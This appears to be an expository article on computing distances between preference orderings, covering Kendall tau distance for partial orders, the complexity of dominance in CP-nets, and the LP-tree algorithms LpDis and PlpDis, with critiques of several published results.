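For two bucket orders, all four measures are easy to compute. Brandenburg and colleagues obtain the nearest-neighbour distance by breaking each ordering's ties according to the other ordering, and any shared ties in the same arbitrary way. They then count the reversed pairs between the two resulting total orders, which takes about n log n steps for n outcomes. For the Hausdorff distance, the first ordering's ties are broken against the second ordering and the second's in agreement with the first, and then the roles are swapped. The nearest-neighbour distance can also be counted directly as D, the number of reversed pairs. *Partial rankings* gives the Hausdorff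 distance as D + max(R₁, R₂), so it is at most twice the penalty distance with p = 1/2.

These shortcuts fail once an ordering contains incomparable pairs, because decisions about such pairs constrain one another. Tom, for example, could not match Nora's rankings of both a–b and b–c. With many outcomes, cycles like this overlap, and it becomes hard to choose which of Nora's rankings to give up. Brandenburg and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a partial order has a linear extension within distance k of a given total order.

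Their proof starts from a problem about drawing graphs. Each of n stars has four leaves on an upper line, joined by straight edges to a centre on a lower line. The order of the leaves is fixed. Deciding whether some order of the centres gives at most k crossings was already known to be NP-complete. Splitting each centre into four points, one for each leaf, turns the drawing into two orderings of the same leaves, and the crossings are their reversed pairs. The upper ordering is the total order. The partial order ranks the four leaves within each star and leaves different stars incomparable, so choosing an extension amounts to arranging the stars on the lower line.

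An extension might now mix the leaves of two stars, which was impossible while each star had a single centre. To prevent this, Brandenburg and colleagues add eight extra outcomes, called "blockers", to each star, four on each side of its leaves. They place the blockers in the total order so that mixing two stars always adds more reversed pairs than it can remove. If the stars stay separate, everything except the original crossings contributes exactly 32n² + 24n to the distance. A drawing with at most k crossings therefore exists exactly when some extension is within 32n² + 24n + k of the total order, so a fast method for computing the distance would also solve the drawing problem.

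The Hausdorff result follows from reversing the total order. Each pair in an extension disagrees with exactly one of a total order and its reverse, so the extension farthest from Nora's ordering is the one nearest to its reverse. One of Tom's extensions is c, b, a, so his farthest extension is at distance 3 from a, b, c. Deciding whether the Hausdorff distance is at most k is coNP-complete. A single extension farther away than k proves that the answer is no, but there is no known short proof that no such extension exists.

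An algorithm can approximate the nearest-neighbour distance. It starts by drawing an arrow for every pair of outcomes, following the partial order where it ranks the pair and the total order elsewhere. For Nora and Tom, the arrows form the cycle c to a, a to b, b to c. The arrow from c to a is fixed because it comes from Tom's partial order, and the task is to reverse as few of the others as possible until no cycle remains. The algorithm first solves a version of this problem that allows fractional decisions, which is easy. It then picks one outcome as a pivot, uses the fractional solution to place each remaining outcome before or after it, and repeats this within each of the two groups. With suitable pivots, the result is at most twice the true distance. In 2011 Brandenburg and colleagues left open whether a similar guarantee is possible for two partial orders.

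Partial orders also make it harder to find the best compromise, the order that minimises the sum of the distances to the given orders. Either of two total orders is a best compromise between them, but finding one for even two partial orders is NP-complete under the nearest-neighbour distance.

| Measure | Nora and Tom | Metric? | Total order against partial order |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTD, p = 1/2 | 2 | yes | one pass over the pairs |
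| Nearest neighbour | 2 | no | NP-complete, factor-2 approximation |
| Hausdorff | 3 | yes | coNP-complete |
| Average over extensions | 7/3 | no | estimate by sampling |

KTD avoids these difficulties because it treats each pair separately. Given the lists of ranked pairs, we can compute it by checking each pair in turn, even for two partial orders. Producing those lists from a CP-net can be hard, but this hardness comes from the compact model, not from the distance.

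### Sampling linear extensions

An ordering can have an enormous number of extensions to average over. If it ranks nothing, all n! total orders are extensions. N1 has 48 extensions for only eight trips. Graham Brightwell and Peter Winkler proved in 1991 that even counting the extensions of a partial order is #P-complete. #P is the class of problems that involve counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists, and its complete problems are at least as hard as the NP-complete ones.

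Ha and Haddawy avoid the count by drawing extensions at random. They use a Markov chain, a process that moves from one extension to the next by small random changes:

1. Start with any linear extension.
2. Toss a coin. On heads, stay put.
3. On tails, pick a random position in the list and exchange the outcome there with the one below it, provided that the result is still a linear extension. Otherwise stay put.
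4. Repeat many times and keep the final list.

For Tom, the chain moves between (c, a, b) and (c, b, a), and between (c, b, a) and (b, c, a). It never swaps c and a when they are adjacent, so c stays above a. Each swap is as likely as its reverse, and a series of swaps can turn any extension into any other, so in the long run the chain visits each extension equally often.

The chain has to run until its starting point stops mattering. If every position is equally likely to be chosen, the bound on the number of steps grows roughly as n⁵ log n. Russ Bubley and Martin Dyer improved this by choosing position i with probability proportional to i(n − i), which favours positions near the middle. The bound then becomes about n³ log(n/ε), where ε is the remaining deviation from a uniform draw. For the 512 outcomes of nine two-valued features and ε = 0.01, even this bound is on the order of a billion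 steps for a single extension.

One can estimate the distance by drawing an extension of each ordering, computing their Kendall distance, and averaging over many such draws. Chebyshev's inequality gives the number of draws, which depends on the variance of the distances divided by the square of their mean. For Nora and Tom this ratio is 2/49, and 327 draws are enough to be within 10 per cent of 7/3 with a probability of at least 95 per cent. Their three extensions can be averaged directly without sampling, but the same formula applies when there are too many to list.

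### Turning the distance into a share

A KTD of 9 means little unless the reader knows how many pairs there were. Dividing the KTD by a count of pairs puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, but researchers have used different counts.

Wicker divides by the maximum for all pairs, including those that neither ordering ranks. Loreggia and colleagues divide by the number of pairs that at least one ordering ranks. For N1 and N2 with p = 1/2, Wicker's divisor gives 9/28 ≈ 0.32 and theirs gives 9/24 ≈ 0.38, because neither net ranks four of the 28 pairs. The two methods agree whenever every pair is ranked in at least one of the orderings. That is true of the chain nets in Wicker's main example, where his distance of 30 out of 56 equals a KTD of 15 out of 28.

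The choice can also change which of two orderings is closer. Suppose Eva ranks a above c and nothing else, which contradicts Tom on the only pair that either of them ranks. Her KTD from Tom is 1, while Nora's is 2.

| Compared with Tom, p = 1/2 | KTD | Divided by all 3 pairs | Divided by pairs ranked by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva (a above c only) | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Nora (a, b, c) | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

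Eva is closer to Tom than Nora is if we divide the distance by the number of all pairs, but Nora is closer if we divide by the number of ranked pairs. Neither answer is wrong. Dividing by all pairs counts a pair that both people leave unranked as agreement, and neither Eva nor Tom ranks b. Dividing by ranked pairs measures how much two people disagree on the pairs that at least one of them ranks, and Eva and Tom disagree on all of those.

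With the second denominator, the normalised distance is 1 exactly when one ordering is the reverse of the other. This requires p to be below 1, because at p = 1 an ordering that ranks nothing would also be at distance 1 from every other ordering. Loreggia and colleagues exclude p = 1 so that each CP-net has a unique most distant net among those that can share with it an order of features that puts parents before children. That most distant net has the same arrows and every table row reversed. If the distance were divided by the number of all pairs instead, N1 and its reverse would be only 19/28 ≈ 0.68 apart, because N1 leaves nine pairs unranked.

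A third possible denominator counts only the pairs that both people rank. Nora and Tom both rank just one pair, and they order it oppositely, so they would be as far apart as possible. The GroupLens news recommender similarly compared users by the articles that both had rated. Ha and Haddawy object that two users with a single article in common could then seem perfectly matched. A later version of GroupLens reduced the similarity score of users with fewer than 50 articles in common.

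Published values also need some care. *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018), a paper on estimating KTD with a neural network, describes the normalisation as division by |U|, where U is the set of outcomes, but that cannot keep the value between 0 and 1. The dinner net for soup and wine has four outcomes in a total order, and reversing that order gives a KTD of 6, so the normalised value would be 1.5. The formula probably should have divided by the number of pairs.

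Dividing KTD by the total number of pairs keeps it a metric as long as the set of outcomes stays the same, because every distance is scaled by the same constant. It is less clear that KTD remains a metric when divided by the number of pairs that at least one ordering ranks, since that number depends on the orderings compared. Loreggia and colleagues introduced this second normalisation without proving that the triangle inequality still holds.

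It does hold for every p from 1/2 up. Take three orderings P, Q and R, and let u be the number of pairs that at least one of them ranks. Let k be the number that only Q ranks, and let D be the KTD between P and R. The direct normalised distance from P to R is D/(u − k). On the detour through Q, neither denominator is larger than u. The two KTDs together are at least D + 2pk, because each of the k pairs adds p on the way to Q and p again on the way from it. The detour is therefore at least

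(D + 2pk)/u.

This is the average of D/(u − k) and 2p, weighted by u − k and k respectively. Since the direct distance, D/(u − k), is at most 1 and 2p is at least 1, the average is at least the direct distance. If two orderings rank nothing, the fraction is 0/0, so one has to define their distance separately as zero.

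## Finding out whether the exact distance can be computed

Computing the KTD between two CP-nets requires working out from their tables which pairs of outcomes each net ranks. This can be done by hand with three features, but with twenty there is no known quick method that works for every pair of acyclic nets. There also seems to be no proof that such a method is impossible. LP-trees are easier, because an exact algorithm can compare two of them without listing any outcomes.

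### The distance between N1 and N2

N1 prefers the train (feature A), the hotel (B) and June (C), and N2 differs only in preferring the plane. To see where their KTD of 4 + 10p comes from, we can group the 28 pairs of trips by the features in which the two trips differ, which gives seven groups of four pairs each.

| Features that differ | Ranked in opposite ways | Ranked by one net only | Ranked by neither | Adds to KTD |
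|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| A and C | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4p |
| B and C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2p |
| Total | 4 | 10 | 4 | 4 + 10p |

In the fourth row, with the month fixed, N1 ranks train and hotel above plane and campsite because the first trip is better on both features. N2 leaves this pair incomparable because it prefers the plane to the train but the hotel to the campsite. N2 ranks plane and hotel above train and campsite, but N1 leaves that pair incomparable. This gives two one-sided pairs for each month, or four in all.

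With p = 1/2, this equals the earlier total of 9, or 0.375 when divided by the 24 pairs that at least one net ranks. The distance between N1 and N3 is the same.

A faster way to get the 9 is to count the ordered pairs that appear in only one of the two lists, since KTD is half that number when p = 1/2. N1 ranks a train trip above a plane trip exactly when the train trip is at least as good in lodging and in month. Lodging allows three possibilities: both trips have the hotel, both have the campsite, or the train trip has the hotel and the plane trip has the campsite. The month also allows three, so N1's list has 3 × 3 = 9 entries that N2's lacks. N2's list has nine entries with the plane above the train that N1's lacks, so KTD is 18/2 = 9.

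The same count works for any number of two-valued features, provided that neither net has arrows. If the nets have m features and disagree about k of them, then with p = 1/2

KTD = 3^m − 2^k × 3^(m−k).

If two nets with twenty features disagree about one feature, the distance between them is 3^19, or 1,162,261,467. We can compute this without looking at any of the 550 billion pairs, so having exponentially many pairs does not by itself make the distance hard to compute.

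The formula also helps interpret normalised values. When two nets without arrows disagree about a single feature, the normalised distance is 0.375 for three features and about 0.25 for twenty. It never falls below 0.25, because about a third of the pairs that each net ranks involve a difference in that feature. One reversed preference out of twenty is therefore enough to produce a distance of about 0.25, which may sound like substantial disagreement.

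### The cost of working through every outcome

The shortcut doesn't work when there are arrows. If the preferred lodging depends on the transport, "at least as good in lodging" has no fixed meaning when one trip is by train and the other by plane. Ranking one trip above another may then require a chain of flips that changes the lodging and later changes it back.

Drawing the whole ordering works for every acyclic net. We make a point for each outcome and an arrow for each swap, from the better outcome to the worse. From each outcome, we follow the arrows and record every outcome we can reach, since these rank below it. After doing this for both nets, we add 0, p or 1 for each pair of outcomes.

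With m two-valued features, there are 2^m starting points and m × 2^(m−1) swaps, so the searches take up to m × 2^(2m−1) steps for each net. That comes to about 1.2 million steps for nine features and 11 trillion for twenty. Each added feature multiplies the number of steps by a little more than four, even when the tables stay small.

### Testing one pair at a time

A *dominance test* checks whether a net ranks one given outcome above another. If such tests were always quick, we could at least compare individual pairs without building the graph of the whole ordering.

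Boutilier and colleagues describe a check that settles some pairs in time proportional to the number of features. It uses only the features on which the two outcomes differ but whose ancestors (parents, their parents and so on) all have the same values in both outcomes. If each outcome has the better value on at least one of these features, the pair is incomparable. If one outcome is better on all of them, the other cannot rank above it, but the two may still be incomparable, and a dominance test has to settle that.

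How hard the test is depends on the shape of the graph. The easiest graphs with arrows are trees, where each feature has at most one parent. For two-valued features, Boutilier and colleagues give an algorithm that looks for a chain of improving flips from the supposedly worse outcome to the better one:

1. Start with the values of the worse outcome.
2. Remove any feature at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value. Repeat as other features become the bottom ones.
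3. If no features are left, the answer is yes.
4. Otherwise, find a feature that can be improved while no remaining feature below it can. Improve it and go back to step 2. If there is no such feature, the answer is no.

Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the plane. She prefers the hotel if she goes by train and the campsite if she flies, and she prefers June if she stays in a hotel and September if she camps. To check whether her net ranks abc′ (train, hotel, September) above a′b′c (plane, campsite, June), the algorithm starts from a′b′c and changes the month to September, which she prefers when camping. The month now has its target value, so the algorithm stops considering it. The lodging cannot be improved yet, because she prefers the campsite when she flies. The algorithm therefore changes the plane to the train, and then the campsite to the hotel. This reaches abc′, so her net does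 rank abc′ above a′b′c.

The order of the flips matters. If the hotel had been flipped first, September would no longer have been an improvement on June. Working from the bottom up avoids this problem, and the algorithm never has to undo a step. In a tree of n features, no feature has to change more than n times, so the test takes on the order of n² steps. Boutilier and colleagues also show that some pairs need chains of about that length.

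The algorithm can fail once a feature has two parents. In one of their examples, a person prefers black to white for both his jacket and his trousers. He prefers a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose he starts with a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt, and the target is a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt. Changing the jacket and then the shirt reaches the target. But the algorithm might change the trousers to black first, and then no improving flip can make them white again.

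If the graph has no loops even when we ignore the direction of the arrows, a more elaborate method still computes the distance in polynomial time, as long as the number of parents is bounded. Its time bound grows as 2^(2k) × n^(2k+3), where n is the number of features and k is the largest number of parents. For ten features with at most two parents each, this expression is 160 million, so it would be faster to search all 1,024 outcomes.

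Beyond these graphs, dominance tests become hard. Boutilier and colleagues prove that they are NP-complete for nets with at most one directed path between any two features. In one such net, A and B are both parents of C and D, so the four arrows form a loop if we ignore their direction. The problem stays hard even when each feature has at most a small constant number of parents.

NP-completeness limits how hard a problem can be, because every "yes" answer must have a proof that can be checked quickly. In these nets, a chain of at most n² flips is such a proof. In other acyclic nets, the shortest chain can be exponentially long if the number of parents is unbounded. Boutilier and colleagues therefore left open whether dominance in acyclic nets is always in NP.

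*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2008) proves that dominance is PSPACE-complete when the graph may contain cycles. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time. It contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. The proof uses a planning problem in which a program looks for a series of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Improving flips correspond to the actions.

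Cyclic nets can arise from ordinary preferences. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who likes red wine with meat and white wine with fish, and also likes meat with red wine and fish with white. Her choice of wine depends on her choice of food and vice versa, yet her preferences are consistent, and no acyclic net gives the same ordering.

Computing KTD also requires determining whether a pair is unranked, which is no easier. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) proves that deciding whether two outcomes are incomparable is coNP-hard.

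### Why hard pairs do not prove a hard total

KTD adds up the results of hard tests, so computing it by running each test is slow. This doesn't prove that KTD is hard to compute, because there may be a way to get the total without finding out how each pair is ranked, as there is for nets without arrows.

The distance between two CP-nets is sometimes easy to compute even when the individual dominance tests are hard. For example, if we reverse every row of every table in any acyclic CP-net with hard dominance tests, we know without testing any pairs that the normalised KTD between the original and reversed nets is exactly 1.

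In this example, the unnormalised KTD is the number of pairs that the original net ranks, so a method that computes KTD exactly for all acyclic nets would have to count those pairs. Counting them looks difficult, but for the same reason as before, the hardness of dominance tests doesn't prove that it is.

A hardness proof would have to turn a known hard problem into a question about KTD. It might, for instance, start from a dominance test and construct two nets whose distance gives the test's answer. This is difficult because we can't change the ranking of one chosen pair and leave everything else alone. Even the smallest change to a table reverses a swap, which can affect every pair whose chains of flips pass through that swap. The change in the total distance then combines the answer for the chosen pair with the answers for many others.

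Even if each dominance test is quick, the exact distance may not be quick to compute. Tests are quick in a tree-shaped net, but twenty features still give 550 billion pairs to test.

### The published hardness proof

Loreggia and colleagues state in Proposition 3.2 that no polynomial-time method can decide whether the KTD between two CP-nets is zero, unless P = NP. If this were true, computing the distance would be hard too, since anyone who can compute it can see whether it is zero.

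KTD is zero exactly when the two nets are *equivalent*, meaning they produce the same ordering. Loreggia and colleagues cite a 2013 paper for the claim that testing equivalence is NP-complete, and conclude that testing for a zero distance must also be hard.

The step from equivalence to zero distance is correct. The problem is that Loreggia and colleagues assume throughout that their nets are acyclic and in minimal form (every arrow represents a real dependency), and equivalence is easy to test for such nets.

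Take two outcomes that differ only in the value of a feature X. The net's ordering ranks them as the table for X prescribes. It can't also rank them the other way, because an acyclic net never ranks an outcome above itself. The ordering therefore determines which value of X is preferred for every combination of values of the other features. In minimal form, the parents of X are exactly the features that affect this preference, so two nets with the same ordering must have the same parents for every feature and the same rows in every table.

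We can therefore test whether the distance is zero just by comparing the tables. This also works if the nets are not in minimal form, because redundant arrows are easy to find. An arrow is redundant if changing the parent's value never changes the preferred order in the child's table.

Loreggia and colleagues note in their introduction that KTD is zero only when both nets have the same dependencies and the same tables. This gives a fast method for the problem that is hard according to the proposition, so the two claims are compatible only if P = NP.

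The cited result, from Santhanam, Basu and Honavar's *Verifying Preferential Equivalence and Subsumption via Model Checking* (2013), is about comparing sets of preference statements in several languages, not just CP-nets. They translate the statements into a graph of states and search it with a program for verifying hardware and software. If the two sets are not equivalent, the program returns a ranking that follows from only one of them. Their 2014 tutorial, *Representing & Reasoning with Qualitative Preferences*, lists equivalence as PSPACE-complete and credits the 2013 work, but Loreggia and colleagues call it NP-complete.

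Neither label supports the proposition, because comparing tables fails only for nets that KTD does not cover. Suppose, for example, that a traveller prefers the hotel if she goes by train and the campsite if she flies, but prefers the plane if she stays in a hotel and the train if she camps. Improving flips then lead from train and hotel to plane and hotel, to plane and campsite, to train and campsite, and back to the start, so every outcome ranks above every other and above itself.

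If we reverse all her tables, the flips follow the same cycle in the opposite direction, and every outcome still ranks above every other. The two nets are therefore equivalent even though their tables are opposite, so comparing the tables gives the wrong answer. But neither net produces a partial order, so KTD is not defined for them.

The way a net is stored can also change the difficulty. Goldsmith and colleagues write the conditions for a preference as logical formulas, which can be exponentially shorter than full tables. One net might prefer the hotel whenever some long formula about the other features is true, and the campsite otherwise, while a second net always prefers the hotel. The two are equivalent exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values, and deciding that is coNP-complete. With such formulas, testing whether the distance is zero is therefore hard even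 for acyclic nets. But this doesn't justify the proposition either, because Loreggia and colleagues use tables with a row for every combination of parent values.

Fargier and Mengin (2021) return to equivalence in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, studying it for a family of languages that includes both CP-nets and LP-trees. A single statement in these languages can change several features at once or apply regardless of the values of some others. Hardness in such a broad language would not carry over to acyclic CP-nets, where comparing the tables is enough to test equivalence.

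### What remains open

Loreggia and colleagues also discuss pairs of nets that are *O-legal*, meaning that they share an order O of the features in which parents come before the features that depend on them. They argue that an O-legal net has at most n − 2 directed paths between any two features. Boutilier and colleagues had proved that dominance is NP-complete for nets in which the number of paths is polynomially bounded. Loreggia and colleagues therefore conjecture that dominance is also NP-complete for O-legal nets, but they leave the question open.

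The bound on the number of paths is wrong. Suppose the second feature depends on the first, and each later feature depends on the two just before it. The number of paths from the first feature to the second, third, fourth and fifth is then 1, 2, 3 and 5. Each number is the sum of the previous two, so there are 6,765 paths to the twentieth feature, but the claimed limit is 18.

Sharing an order also doesn't restrict what a single net can look like, because every acyclic net has at least one order that puts parents before their children. Dominance tests are therefore just as hard for a net from an O-legal pair as for acyclic nets in general. A shared order might still make the distance between two nets easier to compute.

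For two-valued features and full tables, the position is as follows:

| Question | Type of CP-net | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Does the net rank x above y? | Tree-shaped | About n² steps |
| Does the net rank x above y? | At most one directed path between features | NP-complete |
| Does the net rank x above y? | Any acyclic net | NP-hard, and possibly harder than NP |
| Does the net rank x above y? | Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |
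| Is the KTD zero? | Acyclic | Quick, by comparing tables |
| What is the KTD? | No arrows | Quick, by formula |
| What is the KTD? | Any acyclic net | Conjectured to be intractable |

The last row matters most in practice. In their introduction, Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that KTD is intractable because the orderings are exponential in size. No later proof seems to have appeared. The NP-completeness results for explicit partial orders don't prove the conjecture, since they concern the nearest-neighbour distance, and KTD is easy to compute once the ordering is written out.

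The conjecture is plausible because an exact method would have to count the pairs that a net ranks, and there is no obvious way to do so when it is hard to tell whether a net ranks even one given pair. No exact method is currently available for nets of twenty features, but KTD between acyclic CP-nets has not been proven to be NP-hard.

### Why LP-trees are easier

In an LP-tree, the first node on whose feature two outcomes differ alone determines their order, but in a CP-net their order may depend on a long chain of flips that uses rows from several tables.

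Li and Kazimipour use this property to compute the Kendall distance in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*. Their algorithm, LpDis, works with complete LP-trees, in which every feature appears on every branch, so both orderings are total. The two trees may rank the importance of features differently and have different dependencies.

A node decides every pair of outcomes that reach it together and differ on its feature. The two outcomes agree on every feature above the node, and each can take any values below it. For one node from each tree, we can count the pairs that both nodes decide but order in opposite ways. Adding these counts over all combinations of nodes gives the Kendall distance. Each reversed pair is counted exactly once, because no two nodes of the same tree decide the same pair.

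For a pair to belong to both nodes, the two outcomes must agree on every feature above either node and differ on the features of both nodes. They must also have the values that lead to each node. If the two trees require different values of the same feature, no pair belongs to both nodes. The same is true if the feature of one node lies above the other node, because the outcomes would have to both agree and differ on that feature.

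Suppose first that both nodes have the same feature. They order a pair in opposite ways only if their tables disagree. Let ℓ be the number of combinations of parent values for which the tables disagree, leaving out combinations that conflict with the branches leading to the nodes. Let u be the number of other features above either node whose values neither the branches nor these combinations fix. The two outcomes must agree on each of these features, which gives two possibilities per feature. Let r be the number of remaining features, which lie above neither node. Each outcome can have either value there, which gives four possibilities per feature. The number of reversed pairs is

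ℓ × 2^u × 4^r.

If the nodes have different features, a disagreement comes from their importance. Suppose that one node prefers the train and the other prefers the hotel. They agree about train and hotel against plane and campsite, but they disagree about train and campsite against plane and hotel. Whichever values the two nodes prefer, exactly one of the two ways to combine them gives a disagreement. The number of reversed pairs is therefore

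2^u × 4^r,

where u now counts all features above either node that the branches leave open, and r counts the features that are neither above a node nor at one.

The formulas extend to features with more than two values. Each 2 becomes the number of values of the relevant feature, and each 4 becomes the square of that number. In the first formula, ℓ counts every pair of values on which the tables disagree. The second formula gains a factor for each of the two nodes, equal to the number of pairs of values of that node's feature.

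### Comparing two travellers' flights

Li and Kazimipour illustrate the method with two people booking a flight to a conference. The flight can leave early or just in time, by day or by night, and with or without a stop-over.

The first person cares most about the departure date and prefers to leave early. She cares next about the time of day, preferring a day flight, and least about whether there is a stop-over, preferring to have one. None of these preferences depends on the others.

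The second person looks at the time of day first and prefers to fly at night. For night flights, he looks next at the stop-over, which he wants to avoid, and then at the departure date, preferring an early one. For day flights, he looks next at the departure date, preferring to leave just in time, and then at the stop-over, which he wants only if he leaves early.

| Node in the first tree | Node in the second tree | Reversed pairs |
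|---|---|---|
| Departure date | Time of day | 4 |
| Departure date | Departure date, for day flights | 4 |
| Departure date | Stop-over, for night flights | 1 |
| Time of day | Time of day | 8 |
| Stop-over | Stop-over, for day flights | 1 |
| Stop-over | Stop-over, for night flights | 2 |
| Total | | 20 |

The first row compares the two roots. They have different features, and nothing is above them, so u is 0. Only the stop-over remains, so r is 1 and the count is 4. The four pairs each consist of an early day flight and a just-in-time night flight, each with or without a stop-over. The first person prefers the early flight, and the second prefers the night flight.

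In the fourth row, both nodes have the time of day as their feature, and the two people always disagree about it, so ℓ is 1. In the first tree, the departure date lies above this node, so the two flights must leave on the same date, and there are two possible dates. The stop-over can take either of its two values in each flight, which gives four combinations. The result is 1 × 2 × 4 = 8.

The fifth row shows the effect of a dependency. For day flights, the two people disagree about the stop-over only if the flight leaves just in time. These two conditions fix the time of day and the departure date, so just one pair is left.

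The root of the first tree decides 16 of the 28 pairs, of which 9 are reversed. The next node decides 8, all reversed, and the last decides 4, of which 3 are reversed. The Kendall distance is therefore 9 + 8 + 3 = 20. Listing the eight flights in each person's order and counting the inversions gives the same result. Two random orderings would differ on an average of 14 pairs, so these two people have clearly opposed tastes.

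For each node of the first tree, LpDis goes down the second tree from the root and adds up the reversed pairs. It stops on a branch as soon as it meets the same feature, because nothing below can add to the count, and it skips branches that need conflicting values.

The printed pseudocode counts some pairs twice, because it passes the running total to each call for a lower node and then adds the result of that call to the same total. Each call should start from zero and return only the pairs found at that node and below it.

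### How fast the algorithm is

The time LpDis needs grows at most in proportion to the product of the sizes of the two trees, including their tables. Li and Kazimipour tested LpDis on randomly generated trees with two-valued features and compared it with a program that checks every pair of outcomes.

The first experiment put no limit on the trees and consisted of 1,000 tests for each number of features from 1 to 20. With 10 features, LpDis was about 1,000 times as fast as the exhaustive program. Large-scale tests of the exhaustive program were not feasible beyond 11 features, while LpDis took about 15 seconds on average with 20 features.

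In the second experiment, each feature had at most five parents, and the number of nodes in a tree was at most the square of the number of features. LpDis then ran in time that grew only polynomially, and took about 25 seconds for 50 features.

The second result is more impressive. The exhaustive program is a weak competitor, because merge sort counts the reversed pairs in two written-out lists far faster. Li and Kazimipour did not test merge sort, which might well be as fast as LpDis on the unrestricted trees. With 50 features, however, each list would have about 10^15 outcomes, too many to write out.

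The limit on tree size is essential. If every node has a separate branch for each value of its feature, a tree with 20 two-valued features has more than a million nodes, about as many as there are outcomes. A table can also grow exponentially with the number of parents. Li and Kazimipour point out that a tree that large is no more useful than the full ranking. LpDis is fast for people whose priorities fit in a small tree, but the experiments used random trees, so they don't show how often real people's priorities do.

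### Trees that leave out some features

Few people have an opinion about every feature on every branch, so a *partial LP-tree* may stop early. Outcomes that reach the same end point without being separated count as tied, which makes the resulting ordering a bucket order.

*Clustering Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees (Student Abstract)* (Allen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) extends LpDis to these trees. Its algorithm, PlpDis, adds 1 for each pair that the two trees rank in opposite orders and a constant c for each pair tied in only one of the trees. This is the penalty distance for ties described earlier, with c in place of p.

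LpDis already counts the reversed pairs. The new part counts pairs that are tied at an end point of one tree and decided at a node of the other. The two outcomes in such a pair must agree on every feature above the end point or the node, and differ on the node's feature. For two-valued features, the count is again 2^u × 4^r, where u is the number of features above the end point or the node whose values the branches don't fix, and r is the number of remaining features.

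For example, suppose one traveller ranks trips by transport and then lodging and doesn't care about the month. Another has the same preferences but uses the month to break ties. For each of the four combinations of transport and lodging, the first traveller ties the two trips that the second ranks. With c = 1/2, the distance is 4 × 1/2 = 2.

Allen and colleagues use a penalty of c = 1/2 but allow any value from 0 to 1, and leave the best choice for future work. A penalty below 1/2 would not give a metric on bucket orders because, as shown earlier, it would violate the triangle inequality.

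The running time is still polynomial in the size of the trees. Allen and colleagues used the distance to cluster up to 10,000 partial trees that a program had learned from a dataset of car evaluations. Comparing every pair of 10,000 trees means computing about 50 million distances, so a method that lists the outcomes each time would quickly become too slow as the number of features grew.

PlpDis handles missing features but not missing preferences. If a table has no entry for some combination of parent values, the tree may leave outcomes incomparable instead of tied. Li and Kazimipour had left both incomplete tables and inconsistent preferences for future work, and PlpDis solves neither problem.

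## Approximating the distance from the tables of two CP-nets

No exact method can yet handle two nets with arrows and twenty features, but their tables are usually short enough to compare row by row. Loreggia and colleagues used such a comparison to define two approximations of KTD, called O-CPD and I-CPD. *Approximation Algorithms for Preference Aggregation Using CP-Nets* (Ali, Yang and Zilles, 2024) uses a simpler measure, the number of swaps that two nets rank in opposite ways. All three measures add up a weight for each row on which the tables disagree, and they differ only in the weights.

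### Giving both nets the same parents

Two rows are comparable only if they state a preference under the same conditions. Suppose one traveller prefers the hotel when she goes by train and the campsite when she flies. Another prefers the hotel in September and the campsite in June. Her table has a row for each means of transport, and his has a row for each month. To line them up, we give lodging both parents in both nets, and copy each row once for every value of the added parent:

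| Transport and month | She prefers | He prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Train, June | hotel | campsite |
| Train, September | hotel | hotel |
| Plane, June | campsite | campsite |
| Plane, September | campsite | hotel |

They disagree on two of the four rows. The copies add no new preferences, so both orderings stay the same.

If a feature has j parents in one net and k parents after merging, each row of its table in that net becomes 2^(k−j) rows. The number of copies that Loreggia and colleagues print is too high and would turn her two rows into six. The merged table's row count is at most the product of the two original row counts. If a feature has five parents in each net, its two 32-row tables can therefore merge into one with 1,024 rows, which is still manageable.

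Merging can also create a cycle of arrows, for instance when lodging depends on transport in one net and transport depends on lodging in the other. The cycle is harmless because the added arrows are redundant. In the formulas below, m is the number of features, all two-valued, and k is the number of parents a feature has after merging.

### O-CPD: completing both orderings in the same way

O-CPD (O-legal CP-net distance) replaces each net's partial order with one linear extension and takes the Kendall distance between the two extensions. It works only for O-legal nets, which share a feature order O. To build each extension, we sort the outcomes by the first feature in O, with the preferred value on top, then by the second feature, and so on, looking up each preference in the net's tables. An LP-tree whose branches all follow O gives the same ordering.

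We can therefore count the reversed pairs as LpDis does for LP-trees, without writing out the lists. For one row on which the tables disagree, let f be the number of features that come later in O. The row fixes k of the m − 1 − f earlier features. Each of the other earlier features contributes a factor of 2, and each later feature a factor of 4. The row therefore reverses 2^(m−1−f−k) × 4^f = 2^(m−1−k+f) pairs, and

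O-CPD = Σ 2^(m−1−k+f) / (2^(m−1) × (2^m − 1)),

where the sum runs over the rows on which the tables disagree and the denominator is the number of all pairs.

With the order A, B, C, the formula counts 16 of the 28 pairs for N1 and N2 and 4 for N1 and N3, the same as the earlier LP-tree for the trips. O-CPD is therefore 0.571 for N1 and N2 and 0.143 for N1 and N3, while the normalised KTD is 0.375 for both.

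The difference comes entirely from the order we chose, because N1 doesn't rank the features by importance. With the order C, B, A, the two values swap. With B, A, C, the distance between N1 and N2 is 8/28, or 0.286. Averaged over all six orders, this distance is 1/3.

The effect gets much worse with more features. If two nets without arrows disagree about one feature out of twenty, the normalised KTD is about 0.25, but O-CPD is slightly above 0.5 if that feature comes first and about one millionth if it comes last. It is therefore better to compute O-CPD for several permissible orders and report the range. The problem disappears when the arrows allow only one order, as in a chain.

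O-CPD is a metric as long as every comparison uses the same order. It inherits the triangle inequality from the Kendall distance, and it is zero only between identical nets because each list orders every swap as the net's tables prescribe. But choosing a new order for each pair of nets breaks the triangle inequality. For example, N1 and a net that reverses both transport and lodging are 24/28 apart under the order A, B, C. If we go through N2 instead and, at each step, put the feature on which the two nets differ last, each step is 4/28. The total is 8/28, a third of the direct distance.

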